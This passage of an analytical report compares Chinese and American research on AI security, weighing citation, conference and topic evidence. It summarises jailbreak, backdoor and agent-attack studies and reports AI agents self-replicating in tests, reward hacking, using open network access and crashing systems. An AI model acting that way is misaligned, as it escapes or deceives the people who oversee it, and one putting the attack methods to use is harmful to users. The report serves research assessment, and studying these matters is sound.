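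The American fall looks too steep to be entirely real. Moving the five-year period forward by one year only replaces 2018 with 2023. If all years had equal weight, the American share would have to be about 28 points lower in 2023 than in 2018 for the average to fall by 5.6 points. ASPI improved its search terms between the two editions, which probably accounts for part of the fall. China's share hardly changed.

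China's 31.1% share in ASPI's tracker is close to its 32% share of top-cited papers in the Almanac, but the American share is lower in ASPI's data, at 19.5% compared with 26%. Dividing credit for papers between countries would have this effect if American researchers write more of their highly cited papers with colleagues abroad, but the two sources also use different databases and years. Both put China first, ahead of the United States by 27% in the Almanac and by about 60% in ASPI's tracker.

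ASPI's second relevant category, protective cyber security, covers the protection of AI systems along with networks, data and much else. According to ASPI, China had 22.1% of the highly cited papers in 2019–2023, again 1.6 times the runner-up's share (13.7%), but only four of the top ten institutions were Chinese. This category is weaker evidence about AI security because AI is only one part of it.

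The 2026 update covers papers from 2021 to 2025. China leads in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, ASPI's own summary of the update in The Strategist. The summary gives no share for adversarial AI or protective cyber security. ASPI now sells access to the detailed figures, and the three technologies listed as free samples in ASPI's *Research* are unrelated to AI.

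In the summary, adversarial AI is not among the four AI technologies that ASPI now rates as a high monopoly risk. Computer vision and generative AI already had this rating in December 2025, according to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), and machine learning and advanced data analytics have since joined them. ASPI gives the rating when the leading country has at least three times the highly cited research of its nearest rival and at least eight of the top ten institutions. In adversarial AI, China's lead is therefore still less than threefold, or fewer than eight of the top ten institutions are Chinese.

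In 2019–2023, China had 2.4 times the runner-up's share in machine learning, but only 1.6 times in adversarial AI. China's lead in AI security may partly reflect its larger lead in AI research generally. In natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, the United States led narrowly until China overtook it in the 2026 update.

ASPI treats these shares of highly cited research as a leading indicator of how capable a country's technology may become. It doesn't claim that they measure how capable that technology is now.

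### Papers at a security conference

Conference acceptances provide a check that doesn't depend on citations. Conferences are a main outlet for new computer security research, and the leading ones reject most submissions. Reviewers decide before anyone has had time to cite a paper, so acceptances also reflect more recent work than citation counts do.

The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), one of the field's four leading conferences, accepted 265 papers for 2026 and published their titles with every author's institution. Going by their titles, 43 of the papers are about attacking, defending or auditing AI systems, excluding those that only use AI to find software bugs or detect intruders. Each paper counts in full for every country with at least one author's institution, and Hong Kong and Macao count separately from mainland China.

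Of the 43 papers, 24 (56%) have an author in mainland China and 13 (30%) have one in the United States. Five have both. The remaining 11 come from elsewhere, including Germany, the Netherlands, Israel, Australia, India and Singapore. Including Hong Kong would raise the Chinese figure to 25.

The gap depends on how broadly AI security is defined. A wider count adds methods for training or running models on private data, deepfake detectors and some borderline cases, such as a study of censorship in Chinese chatbots. Of the 68 papers in this count, 33 have an author in mainland China and 26 have one in the United States. American groups wrote more of the added papers than Chinese groups did, so China's lead falls from 11 papers to seven.

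The counting rule matters less here than in ASPI's tracker. Dividing each of the 43 papers among its authors, as ASPI does, gives mainland China about 19 papers and the United States about 10. Several papers that count fully for China under the first rule have mostly Singapore-based or Australia-based authors, and some that count fully for the United States have mostly China-based authors. One study of jailbreaks, for example, has seven authors at Zhejiang University and Alibaba and one at the University of Chicago.

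A single year of one conference is a small sample, and it favours researchers who come from computer security. Machine learning researchers often send their work on attacks to machine learning conferences, and companies may just post theirs online. NDSS is better evidence that Chinese groups can get many papers through demanding review than of the exact size of their lead.

Counting papers also gives equal weight to very different work. Two papers accepted for 2026 by USENIX, which organises another of the four conferences, are an example. A Zhejiang University team compared seven ways of jailbreaking five language models and found that jailbreaks strengthen the components inside the models that favour agreeing to a request and suppress those that favour refusing it. American researchers at RSAC Labs and George Mason University attacked agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. They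 sent the systems requests that caused misleading error messages, which led the agents to make harmful "repairs", and then built a defence that cleans the messages before an agent reads them. Each paper would add one to its country's total, although the first mainly explains a known weakness and the second demonstrates a new way to attack a working product.

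## How far can publication and citation counts be trusted?

Publication and citation counts show that China and the United States produce most of the influential research on AI security, but they can't measure the gap precisely. Many of the known biases are modest, and they don't all favor the same country. The largest bias is in citation counts, because Chinese papers get more than half of their citations from other Chinese papers.

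Conference counts avoid that problem, but they can go wrong in other ways, as a recent count from Stanford University illustrates.

### A lead that changed hands in one year

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts "responsible AI" papers at six AI conferences. The United States led China by 788 papers to 322 in 2024, but China led by 812 to 394 in 2025. The American count fell by exactly half, although the total for all countries rose from 1,278 to 1,521.

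"Responsible AI" is much broader than AI security. It also includes fairness, privacy, explainability and safety. Security and safety together accounted for 641 of the 2025 papers, and Stanford gives no country split for them. This group is also a loose match for AI security, because its keywords include "fraud detection", which is a use of AI, but not "jailbreak", "backdoor" or "prompt injection". The general term "attacks" probably catches many papers on those subjects, though.

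The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), gave different national figures for 2024:

| | 2024, as first published | 2024, as revised | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| All papers | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |
| US share of papers | 52% | 62% | 26% |
| Chinese share of papers | 21% | 25% | 53% |

A real change in research can't easily explain the reversal. Stanford HAI says the reversal is consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall, but China already had that lead in 2024, when the United States had more than twice as many responsible AI papers. The 2025 edition had described the geographic pattern as relatively consistent since 2019.

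Stanford did change its method. For the 2025 edition, people checked the topic of every paper the keyword search found. For the 2026 edition, according to its appendix, people checked only papers with the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model sorted the rest from titles and abstracts. The totals for earlier years are identical in both editions, so Stanford apparently used the new method only for the 2025 papers. This could have changed the mix of papers, but it is hard to see why it would remove hundreds of American ones.

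The rule for assigning papers to countries probably changed too, because the national figures for 2024 rose while the total stayed the same. Stanford HAI doesn't state the rule in either edition's description of its method. Joint papers clearly count more than once, since the counts for the ten leading places in 2025 add up to 1,811, 290 more than the number of papers. In the earlier edition, the top ten's combined count exceeded the total by only 55. But the revision raised the American and Chinese figures for 2024 by similar proportions, 18% and 20%, so it can't explain why the leading country changed a year later.

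An accidental swap of the two countries' labels for 2025 would fit the numbers well. The true American figure would then have risen from 788 to 812 and the Chinese one from 322 to 394, an unremarkable year. Stanford's map of totals for 2019–2025 offers a partial check. Its highest band ends at 3,900 papers. The United States had 3,158 by 2024 on the earlier count, so adding 812 would take it past that limit, but adding 394 would not. A swap made only in drawing the 2025 chart is therefore unlikely, but a swap in the underlying data would have affected the map as well.

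Figures for other places suggest that part of the change is real. Singapore rose from 39 papers to 112 and Hong Kong from 46 to 98, far more than the revision could account for, while Germany fell from 80 to 68. China's roughly two-to-one lead in 2025 is also similar to its lead at the NDSS security conference, so China may really have been ahead that year. The collapse of the American figure is much more likely to come from a change of method or an error than from a real drop in research, and the two years aren't good evidence of a trend.

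### Papers in Chinese and topics chosen by software

ETO says it limits the *Research Almanac* to papers with an English title or abstract because Chinese policies have made data on Chinese-language publications hard to obtain, and its database has relatively few of them. Many Chinese journals print English abstracts, so their papers would qualify if they were in the database. The missing data therefore probably matter more than the language rule.

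This gap makes China's output look smaller than it is. It also leaves out any citations that the missing papers make, most of which probably go to other Chinese work. But it may raise China's citations per paper and hit rate, because foreign researchers rarely cite papers they can't read, so adding thousands of such papers would lower both. The effect is probably small for the academic core of AI security, since the leading conferences publish in English. It is larger for the Chinese military and police, whose researchers publish mostly in Chinese.

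Errors in sorting papers by topic matter less if they affect all countries equally. A program that wrongly excludes a tenth of American papers and a tenth of Chinese ones leaves the ratio unchanged. Errors can distort the comparison when researchers in different countries describe similar work in different words. A Chinese author translating *anquan* may write "safety" where an American would write "security", and software that reads titles and abstracts may classify the two papers differently. A search for established terms such as "adversarial" would overstate China's share if American groups stopped using them sooner. Nobody has measured this effect for AI security.

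### Joint papers and Hong Kong

ETO uses whole counting for joint papers, while ASPI uses fractional counting, which divides the credit. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, provide figures that show what joint papers do to a comparison. They separated AI papers from 2017–2021 into those with American but no Chinese authors, those with Chinese but no American authors, and those with both. The last two rows below add the joint papers to each side, as whole counting does:

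| AI papers, 2017–2021 | Papers | Citations per paper | Among the 10% most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States without China | 67,988 | 19.1 | 23.7% |
| China without the United States | 107,112 | 14.2 | 17.0% |
| Both countries | 28,428 | 24.5 | 28.5% |
| United States, whole counting | 96,416 | 20.7 | 25.1% |
| China, whole counting | 135,540 | 16.4 | 19.4% |

Without joint US-China papers, China has 58% more papers than the United States. Including them cuts its lead to 41%, because adding the same number to both totals shrinks the percentage gap. The joint papers also raise China's citations per paper by 15%, but America's by only 8%. Whole counting, which credits each joint paper in full to both countries, therefore makes the United States look stronger on volume and China look stronger on average influence.

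Whether international papers are counted can change the year in which China overtakes the United States. Min and colleagues found that China passed the United States in yearly AI papers in 2014 if they counted only papers written entirely within one country, and in 2015 if they included international ones. Across all AI papers from 2000 to 2019, the United States led by 14% with international papers and 2.5% without them.

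*The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that papers with no foreign co-author grew from 77% of China's scientific publications in 2018 to 82% in 2025. Their average citation impact rose from 0.849 to about 1.01, on a scale where 1 is the world average for the field. China's papers with foreign co-authors averaged between 1.72 and 1.86 from 2018 to 2022, so they still raise the country's overall average.

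Counting Hong Kong separately from the mainland lowers China's figures slightly. Stanford lists Hong Kong fifth in 2025, with 98 papers. Adding these to the mainland's 812 would give at most 910, and probably fewer, since papers with authors in both places would count only once. Separate counting also makes a paper by colleagues in Shenzhen and Hong Kong look international, and a Hong Kong researcher's citation of a mainland paper look foreign. Software can misread addresses such as that of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's campus in Shenzhen, which is on the mainland.

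### Which conferences and which years

Stanford chose six conferences, four on AI in general and two on ethics and fairness. In 2025 responsible AI made up about 8% of papers at each general conference, and 55% and 67% at the two specialised ones. None of the six is a security conference. Stanford HAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its privacy count was probably too low because some privacy research appears elsewhere, such as at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

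The same gap affects research on attacks. Chinese groups do well at NDSS, so a count that leaves out security conferences probably understates their work. Counting only security conferences probably favours China.

Time affects citation counts more than paper counts. If both countries' output on adversarial machine learning changed at a steady pace between 2019 and 2024, about 43% of the Chinese papers in the *Almanac* date from the last two years of that period, compared with 32% of the American ones. China's papers are therefore newer on average and have had less time to be cited, which lowers its citations per paper regardless of quality. The hit rate largely avoids this problem because it compares papers from the same year.

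### How many of China's citations come from home?

Researchers usually cite their compatriots more than chance would predict. *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (2024) reports a significant national preference in 71 countries in 2017, including the 49 most productive. The dispute over China is about whether its preference is unusually strong.

The most detailed case that it is comes from *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025), which traced 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading journals across 20 fields of science. The study divided the credit for each cited and citing paper among the countries in its authors' addresses.

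A large country will receive many citations from home simply because it has many researchers. To allow for this, they asked how citations would spread if every country cited others in proportion to its own size, and then subtracted that expected share from the real one:

home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's papers

China received 57.2% of its citations from home. Its size would predict about 14.9%, so its home bias was 42.3 percentage points, the largest of any major country. The expected shares and the ratios in this table follow from their published figures:

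| Country | Citations from home | Expected from size | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 points | 3.8 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 points | 15.5 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 points | 7.4 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 points | 1.8 |

China's bias was already 28.5 points in 2000 and has grown steadily since, while other countries' levels stayed fairly stable. It was the largest in 18 of the 20 fields, including computer science. The result also held after the economists allowed for geographic distance, language similarity and changes over time in each field, with China's bias at least seven times that of the average country.

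To see how home citations affect rankings, Qiu and colleagues reduced each country's home citations to the number its size would predict. Before the adjustment, China ranked second with 16.9 million citations, behind the United States with 81 million. Afterward, it ranked fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany, and its citations per paper fell from 39.7 to 23.0.

The adjustment amounts to removing 42.3% of China's citations and 15.9% of America's. If the same proportions applied to the *Almanac*'s papers on adversarial machine learning, the American lead in total citations would grow from 13% to about 65%. This only illustrates how much home bias could matter, because the economists studied leading journals across all of science, whereas much AI research appears at conferences.

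### The replies

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from over 44 million publications dated 1980 to 2025. They assigned each paper to the country of its first author. To estimate what share of citations would go to papers from the same country if researchers ignored nationality, they randomly shuffled the citation links between papers ten times, keeping each paper's publication year, number of references and citation count the same.

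They then divided the actual share of citations from home by the share expected by chance. China's ratio stayed above 1, so its papers still receive more citations from home than chance predicts. But the ratio has been falling and is low among the five countries they studied (China, the United States, India, Britain and Germany). Much of the growth in home citations therefore comes from the growing number of Chinese papers.

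The two teams disagree partly because one subtracts the expected share of home citations from the actual share, while the other divides the actual share by the expected one. In the table above, China has the largest difference but a much lower ratio than India or Iran. Small countries reach high ratios more easily because their expected share is tiny. A country with 15% of the world's papers could have a ratio of at most 6.7, even if every citation came from home, and one with 30% could reach only 3.3. China's ratio may therefore have fallen partly because the maximum possible ratio drops as its share of papers grows, which makes the fall weaker evidence of a fading preference than Deng and colleagues suggest. On the economists' figures, China's ratio is still about twice the American one.

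Deng and colleagues looked at the references researchers give as well as the citations they receive. The share of Chinese authors' references that go to Chinese work has risen and is approaching the share that American authors give to American work. The high share of Chinese papers' citations that comes from within China therefore depends both on how often Chinese researchers cite one another and on how often foreign researchers cite Chinese work.

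Foreign researchers, particularly Americans, seem to overlook Chinese work. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay found in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022) that Chinese chemistry articles receive only half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries do, before adjusting for differences between the articles. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports that the United States shows almost no tendency to cite Chinese research, while China's tendency to cite American research is far greater.

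Removing home citations therefore introduces a bias of its own, because the remaining count depends on foreigners, who are more inclined to cite American papers. It also discards some deserved citations, since Chinese authors should cite Chinese work when it is the best on a subject. The economists did find that, in countries with a strong home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to share a topic with the article they cite. That suggests some home citations are ceremonial or strategic, but the economists didn't test why Chinese researchers cite Chinese work.

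The evidence closest to AI security covers AI as a whole. For papers from 2000 to 2019, Min and colleagues found that Chinese AI research received at most half of its citations from abroad, while American AI research received more than half. They thought this might reflect the audience more than the quality of the papers. None of these studies isolates AI security, so the exact effect on its citation counts is unknown.

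The bias also affects the hit rate, because a paper can enter the top 10% on citations from its own country. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy found that 62% of the citations to China's top-cited papers, across science, came from within China, compared with 24% for the United States. Deng and colleagues quote these figures as the source of much of the scepticism, but their objection applies here too, because the raw percentages don't adjust for China's size.

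They also tried to measure originality. A paper scores well on their measure if later researchers cite it without also citing the older work it used, and if newer papers don't displace it in the same way. Chinese papers have moved towards Western levels in displacing older work. They still lag in avoiding being displaced by newer papers, though that gap is narrowing. The measure uses the same citation data, so a strong home bias could distort it too.

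### Research that leaves no trace in the counts

Some of the most important AI security work is never published. ETO cannot know how much military and commercial research goes unpublished, or how including it would change its results. Few of the papers it counts come from OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance or DeepSeek. A company that finds a new jailbreak in its own model has good reason to fix it quietly, and a detailed description of its defence could help attackers.

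Leaving out company work probably understates American research more than Chinese research, because American developers have had larger teams devoted to protecting advanced models. This judgement is based on the companies' known activities, since their unpublished research can't be compared directly. It is much harder to guess which country's research is understated more by leaving out classified work. Both governments have reasons to hide what they know about attacking AI systems, so a country that publishes little on the subject may be doing very little or a great deal.

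Attacks and defences also earn citations for different reasons. A successful attack becomes a standard test that later defence papers may cite. A defence can collect citations because other researchers keep breaking it. Adaptive attackers broke most of the defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but every paper describing one of those defences still counts towards its country's total. A filter that protects millions of users may earn no citations if its developer never describes it publicly.

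Before even a sound published defence can protect anyone, engineers have to make it fast and cheap enough to run and make sure that it doesn't block ordinary requests. They also have to keep updating it as attackers adapt.

### Each indicator and its bias

In this table, an indicator "favours" a country if it makes that country look stronger than a complete and neutral measure would.

| Indicator | Main bias | Whom it favours |
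|---|---|---|
| Number of English-language papers | Misses work published only in Chinese | United States |
| Average citations of English-language papers | Leaves out Chinese-language papers that few foreigners cite | Probably China |
| Papers sorted by topic with software | Depends on the words authors use | Unclear; China if the software relies on older terms |
| Number of papers, whole counting | Adds joint papers to both totals, narrowing the gap | United States |
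| Citations per paper, whole counting | Joint papers raise the lower average more | China |
| Counts that separate Hong Kong | Leave out work many would call Chinese | United States, slightly |
| Papers at AI conferences | Miss work sent to security conferences | Probably the United States |
| Papers at security conferences | Miss work sent to machine learning conferences or posted online | Probably China |
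| Citations per paper over several years | Newer papers have had less time to collect citations | United States |
| Total citations | Include many from home | China, though American neglect of Chinese work offsets part of this |
| Top-cited papers and hit rate | Citations from home can lift a paper into the top 10% | China, with the same offset |
| Citations from abroad only | Foreign researchers cite American work more readily | United States |
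| All published research | Misses unpublished company work | Probably China |
| All published research | Misses classified work | Unknown |
| Citations to attacks and defences | Don't show whether a defence works | Whoever writes the standard attacks and tests |

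## In which topics is China ahead, and in which behind?

Chinese groups are strongest in attacks on image-recognition systems and in backdoors, and also publish a lot on jailbreaks. They have done less on how models work inside and on how people could lose control of them, although both gaps look smaller in 2026 than they did in 2024. American and European groups made most of the field's standard attacks and tests. Chinese researchers may well publish more attacks than defences, but the field as a whole does too.

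The evidence for these judgements is weaker than for total output. ETO gives each country a single total for adversarial machine learning, not broken down by type of attack. Comparisons by topic therefore depend on specialists' opinions, small collections of papers and the origins of a few widely used tools.

### What Chinese groups choose to study

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of the most capable ("frontier") models. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, covered papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. Alignment was the most common topic. Concordia AI judged the work on robustness to be strong but found little on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

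The selection rules affected this result. Concordia AI included only studies of large models or of AI for scientific research, which left out most of the older work on image classifiers. It also aimed to cover safety more than security. It included research on resistance to adversarial attack and on the misuse of models for cyberattacks or weapons, but excluded research on protecting model weights and training data.

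Concordia AI identified the leading groups by looking at the last two or three authors listed on each paper, who usually supervise the work. A group qualified if one of its researchers held that position on at least three papers. Eleven groups did, most of them at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. One was Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. Eight of the 11 had a supervising author with a best-paper award or nomination, or a top-2% place in Stanford's citation-based ranking of scientists. Concordia AI took this as a sign that good work would follow, but called the measures incomplete and slow to reflect change.

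The latest edition came out on July 14, 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Its main figures appear in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026):

| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per month | About 6 on average from April to October 2023, then nearly 15 | About 36 in June 2025, 57 in April 2026 |
| Key groups | 11 | 28 |
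| Where the groups are | Mostly universities | 20 of the 28 at universities |

Monthly output grew almost fourfold in two years, though the true rise may be somewhat smaller, because the 2024 figure is a six-month average, April 2026 is a single month, and papers bunch together before conference deadlines. The 17 extra key groups need not be new. If Concordia AI kept its threshold of three papers, a general rise in output would push many existing teams over it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory alone co-wrote about one paper in ten.

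The database contains only Chinese work, so it can show which topics Chinese groups favour, but not whether they are ahead of anyone else.

### Image attacks, backdoors and jailbreaks

Of China's reputed strengths in AI security, attacks on vision systems have the longest record, including Tsinghua's wins in Google's 2017 contest and the Tencent experiments on Tesla cars. Much of this strength probably comes from China's strength in computer vision as a whole, where ASPI sees a high risk of monopoly. Concordia AI left out small models, so its praise for Chinese robustness research is based on little of this older work.

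That praise rested on newer work. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI, part of Tencent, planted backdoors in agents that shop online or use software tools, and the attacks often worked. An agent takes a series of steps, and a hidden trigger can change any one of them, such as which product it picks. A Tsinghua group simulated a team of chatbots to test how far cooperating agents could be led astray. The Shanghai AI Laboratory rewrote plain-language requests as program code to test whether models that had learned to refuse harmful requests in plain language would also refuse them as code. All of this was public by May 2024, so Chinese groups were not late to study agents.

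In backdoor research, China also supplies a common tool, BackdoorBench.

The claim is less secure for jailbreaks. Chinese groups publish many of them, but Chinese institutions often rely on foreign work for overviews. CAICT did so in its 2025 report, and ChinAI notes that the Tencent Research Institute had also highlighted OWASP's list of weaknesses. This is better evidence of which summaries Chinese analysts find convenient than of whose attacks are best. Still, if China clearly led the subject, its institutions would probably use more Chinese work.

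### How models work inside

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. The work matters for security because a developer who knows which part of a model produces refusals can check whether an attack or further training has disabled it.

In 2024, interpretability was China's clearest gap in Concordia AI's data. Concordia AI attributed this partly to its own rule for which papers count, since a lot of interpretability research uses models too small to qualify. The two examples it gave were rather far from security. A Peking University group trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect what the model took different characters in a story to believe. Ma Yi's team at the University of Hong Kong was designing a model in which every step has a mathematical explanation.

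By 2025 the subject was much easier to find. In a round-up of Chinese papers from June to September of that year, AI Safety in China named 13, and at least four of them examined models' internal workings:

- *NeuroBreak*, from Zhejiang University, looks for the mechanisms inside a model that jailbreaks exploit.
- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance worked on "safety neurons", the small parts of a model on which its refusals depend, and on keeping them intact when a customer trains the model further.
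- *Safe-SAIL*, from Renmin University, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's tangled internal activity into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one idea. The team used them to map features related to safety.
- Hangzhou Dianzi University and Case Western Reserve University in Ohio studied how a model's internal signs of truthfulness change when someone instructs it to deceive.

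The newsletter's editors chose these papers because they found them interesting, so four in 13 is not an estimate of China's output. But the list shows several institutions working on a topic where there seemed to be almost no Chinese work a year earlier. Most of the four papers start from a security or safety problem, such as why a jailbreak works, rather than trying to explain a whole model. So does the Zhejiang study of seven jailbreaks that USENIX accepted for 2026. Chinese interpretability research may therefore be growing out of the country's existing strength in work on attacks.

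The main techniques still came from outside China. Anthropic and other American and British researchers made sparse autoencoders popular for language models in 2023, and *Safe-SAIL* applies the method to a new purpose.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It belongs to safety more than to security, but the two fields share methods. Testers in both have to find out whether a model will deceive them, and some defences against a hijacked agent also work against one that misbehaves on its own.

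For years, foreign observers could not tell whether Chinese scientists and officials worried about risks from AI. In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote that the evidence had changed, and pointed to a growing number of research papers, public statements and government documents. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts two laboratory heads, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, among the most vocal on the subject. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the first meeting of TC260's working group on AI safety in March 2026.

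CAICT provides the most direct Chinese comparison of work at home and abroad. In a November 2025 report, summarised by AI Safety in China, it found that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods, but that foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers concentrate on whether a model complies with the country's laws, policies and values. CAICT is itself a tester, and outsiders describe the field in the same way.

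CAICT ranks risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because they are likely but not very severe. It gave medium to low priority to loss of control because, although the harm would be very severe, CAICT thought it unlikely soon. It still recommended long-term monitoring. That ranking depends on a forecast about timing, which could change quickly as agents improve.

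CAICT's own tests have not always covered loss of control. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, included sections on a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", as ChinAI reported. The update a year later left such topics out, but they returned in February 2026, only three months after the report that ranked loss of control so low.

University and state laboratories have been steadier. Tianjin University's OpenEval was already testing for power-seeking in 2024. In 2025, according to AI Safety in China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory studied whether agents would copy themselves without being asked. It tested them in two situations that might lead them to do so, one in which demand on the system the agent managed suddenly spiked and another in which the agent lost some of its computing resources. The researchers recorded how far each agent got through four stages: noticing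 that the situation called for action, forming the intention to replicate, making a working copy, and checking that the copy had achieved its purpose.

Recording the stages separately lets a tester distinguish a model that never considers copying itself from one that tries and fails. A single pass-or-fail score would hide this difference. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The researchers designed the situations to bring out this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

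The gap is widest among companies. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, the Indian Express reported in October 2026. It found that no major developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent count for American companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their main releases. Chinese developers may run such tests and keep the results private.

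Chinese developers publish some work on AI agents that behave in unintended ways. Alex Colville, an analyst at ASPI, reviewed their technical papers for *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Several describe reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task its developers intended. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June 2026 that reward hacking is an unavoidable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal. Other papers describe agents that used network access left open in their test environments, or that crashed a company's own systems. No Chinese developer reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment.

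On the published evidence, China's weakness in this area is mainly in what its companies test and disclose. There is less evidence that Chinese academic researchers neglect the subject.

### Protecting models that anyone can alter

Chinese groups also do a lot of work on keeping open-weight models safe once anyone can download and retrain them, though lists of their strengths often omit this topic. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which gives the country's researchers an unusually practical reason to study it.

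*SDD*, a defence from South China University of Technology in the 2025 round-up, makes a model respond to a harmful request with a harmless answer to a different question instead of a refusal. A request for bomb-making instructions might return a recipe for coffee. The aim is to tie the model's ability to follow instructions to this behaviour, so that an attacker who trains it to give harmful answers also damages its ability to follow any instruction and ends up with a model that is not much use.

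Peking University and Tsinghua worked on unlearning, to remove dangerous knowledge altogether. Many earlier methods train a model to do badly on the unwanted material, which tends to suppress the knowledge without deleting it. The Beijing team instead used projection, an operation that discards part of the model's internal signal. In the simplest kind of projection, a signal h loses whatever part of it points in a chosen direction u (a vector of length 1):

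h′ = h − (h · u) u

Many different signals h give the same h′, so nobody can recover h from h′. The researchers argue that even retraining cannot bring the knowledge back. In tests that removed topics drawn from a set of school science questions and a test of hazardous knowledge, their method did better than the ones they compared it with.

Both results come from the teams that invented the defences, so both methods need tests against adaptive attackers like those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Projection can destroy what a model knew, but someone who already has dangerous material could still try to teach it to the model again.

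### Who made the standard tools?

Researchers often describe Chinese AI as quicker to extend methods than to originate them. One way to test this is to see where the tools that other researchers treat as standard came from. The table gives nine well-known ones:

| Tool | What researchers use it for | Where its authors worked | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack | Finding the smallest change that fools an image model | University of California, Berkeley | 2017 |
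| BadNets | The basic backdoor attack | New York University | 2017 |
| Momentum attack | Fooling models the attacker can't inspect | **Tsinghua**, with Intel | 2017 |
| TRADES | Training image models to resist small changes | Mostly American universities | 2019 |
| AutoAttack | Checking whether a defence really works | University of Tübingen, Germany | 2020 |
| RobustBench | Ranking defended image models | Tübingen, EPFL in Switzerland, Princeton | 2020 |
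| BackdoorBench | Comparing backdoor attacks and defences | **Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen**, and a Xi'an university | 2022 |
| HarmBench | Comparing jailbreaks and defences | American universities and a non-profit | 2024 |
| AgentDojo | Testing agents against prompt injection | ETH Zurich | 2024 |

The origin of a standard test matters because whoever writes it decides what counts as progress for everyone who uses it. Before AutoAttack, developers of defences chose and tuned the attacks in their own tests, and a badly tuned attack made a weak defence look strong. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack from several attacks that need no tuning, so that everyone could run the same test.

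Two of the nine tools (22%) are Chinese, but the sample is very small and favours names familiar from English-language papers. A longer list could reasonably include Tsinghua's Agent-SafetyBench, which supplied more tasks than AgentDojo to the international network's 2025 joint test on fraud and data leaks, and FigStep, an early and widely known Tsinghua-led study of jailbreaks that use pictures. Adding these two would raise the Chinese share to four in 11, or 36%. China's share of the top-cited papers on adversarial machine learning is 32%, which falls between those two figures, so the sample can't show whether China has made fewer standard tools than its share of papers would suggest.

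The type of contribution is more informative than the topic. Several Chinese contributions built on American work. The momentum attack improved an American method, BackdoorBench organised a subject that the New York team had helped to open, and Microsoft Research Asia worked on improving Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles. Zhejiang University's DolphinAttack is a strong counterexample, because it was the first of its kind.

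Chinese teachers also seem to think the foundations came from abroad. The bibliography of a Fudan University textbook on AI safety lists nine works led by Nicholas Carlini, who co-developed the Carlini–Wagner attack, and two led by Dong Yinpeng, first author of the momentum paper. It also lists BadNets and the paper that introduced AutoAttack. Textbooks give most space to older work, so the bibliography is weak evidence of who is originating ideas now.

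Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models, also includes safety tests from other groups, such as one for truthfulness and another for resistance to adversarial text, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* by the American think tank IAPS. The laboratory has also written its own tests, including SALAD-Bench. Chinese companies sometimes write testing standards too. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental body, published two standards for testing AI security. Western and Chinese companies helped to write or review them, and employees of Ant Group wrote most of the one on language models.

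A focus on popular topics may help explain why Chinese researchers tend to extend other people's ideas. In a 2026 index of AI research, mainland China's work was the most concentrated on hot topics, while American work covered a broader range, according to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). Researchers who gather around popular problems will improve existing methods quickly and open fewer new subjects. The index covers all of AI, though, and AI security may differ.

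The other explanation is about who decides what to study. In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, Nick Corvino argues that China's state-centred system is more hierarchical and leaves less room for strange or unpopular questions. A young American can spend years at a small non-profit on an idea that neither the government nor a big developer cares about yet, and Corvino found few such jobs in China. This explanation fits research on loss of control, which was a fringe subject until recently. It fits research on adversarial attacks much less well, because universities fund that work through ordinary grants and its results are easy to judge.

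### Attack and defence

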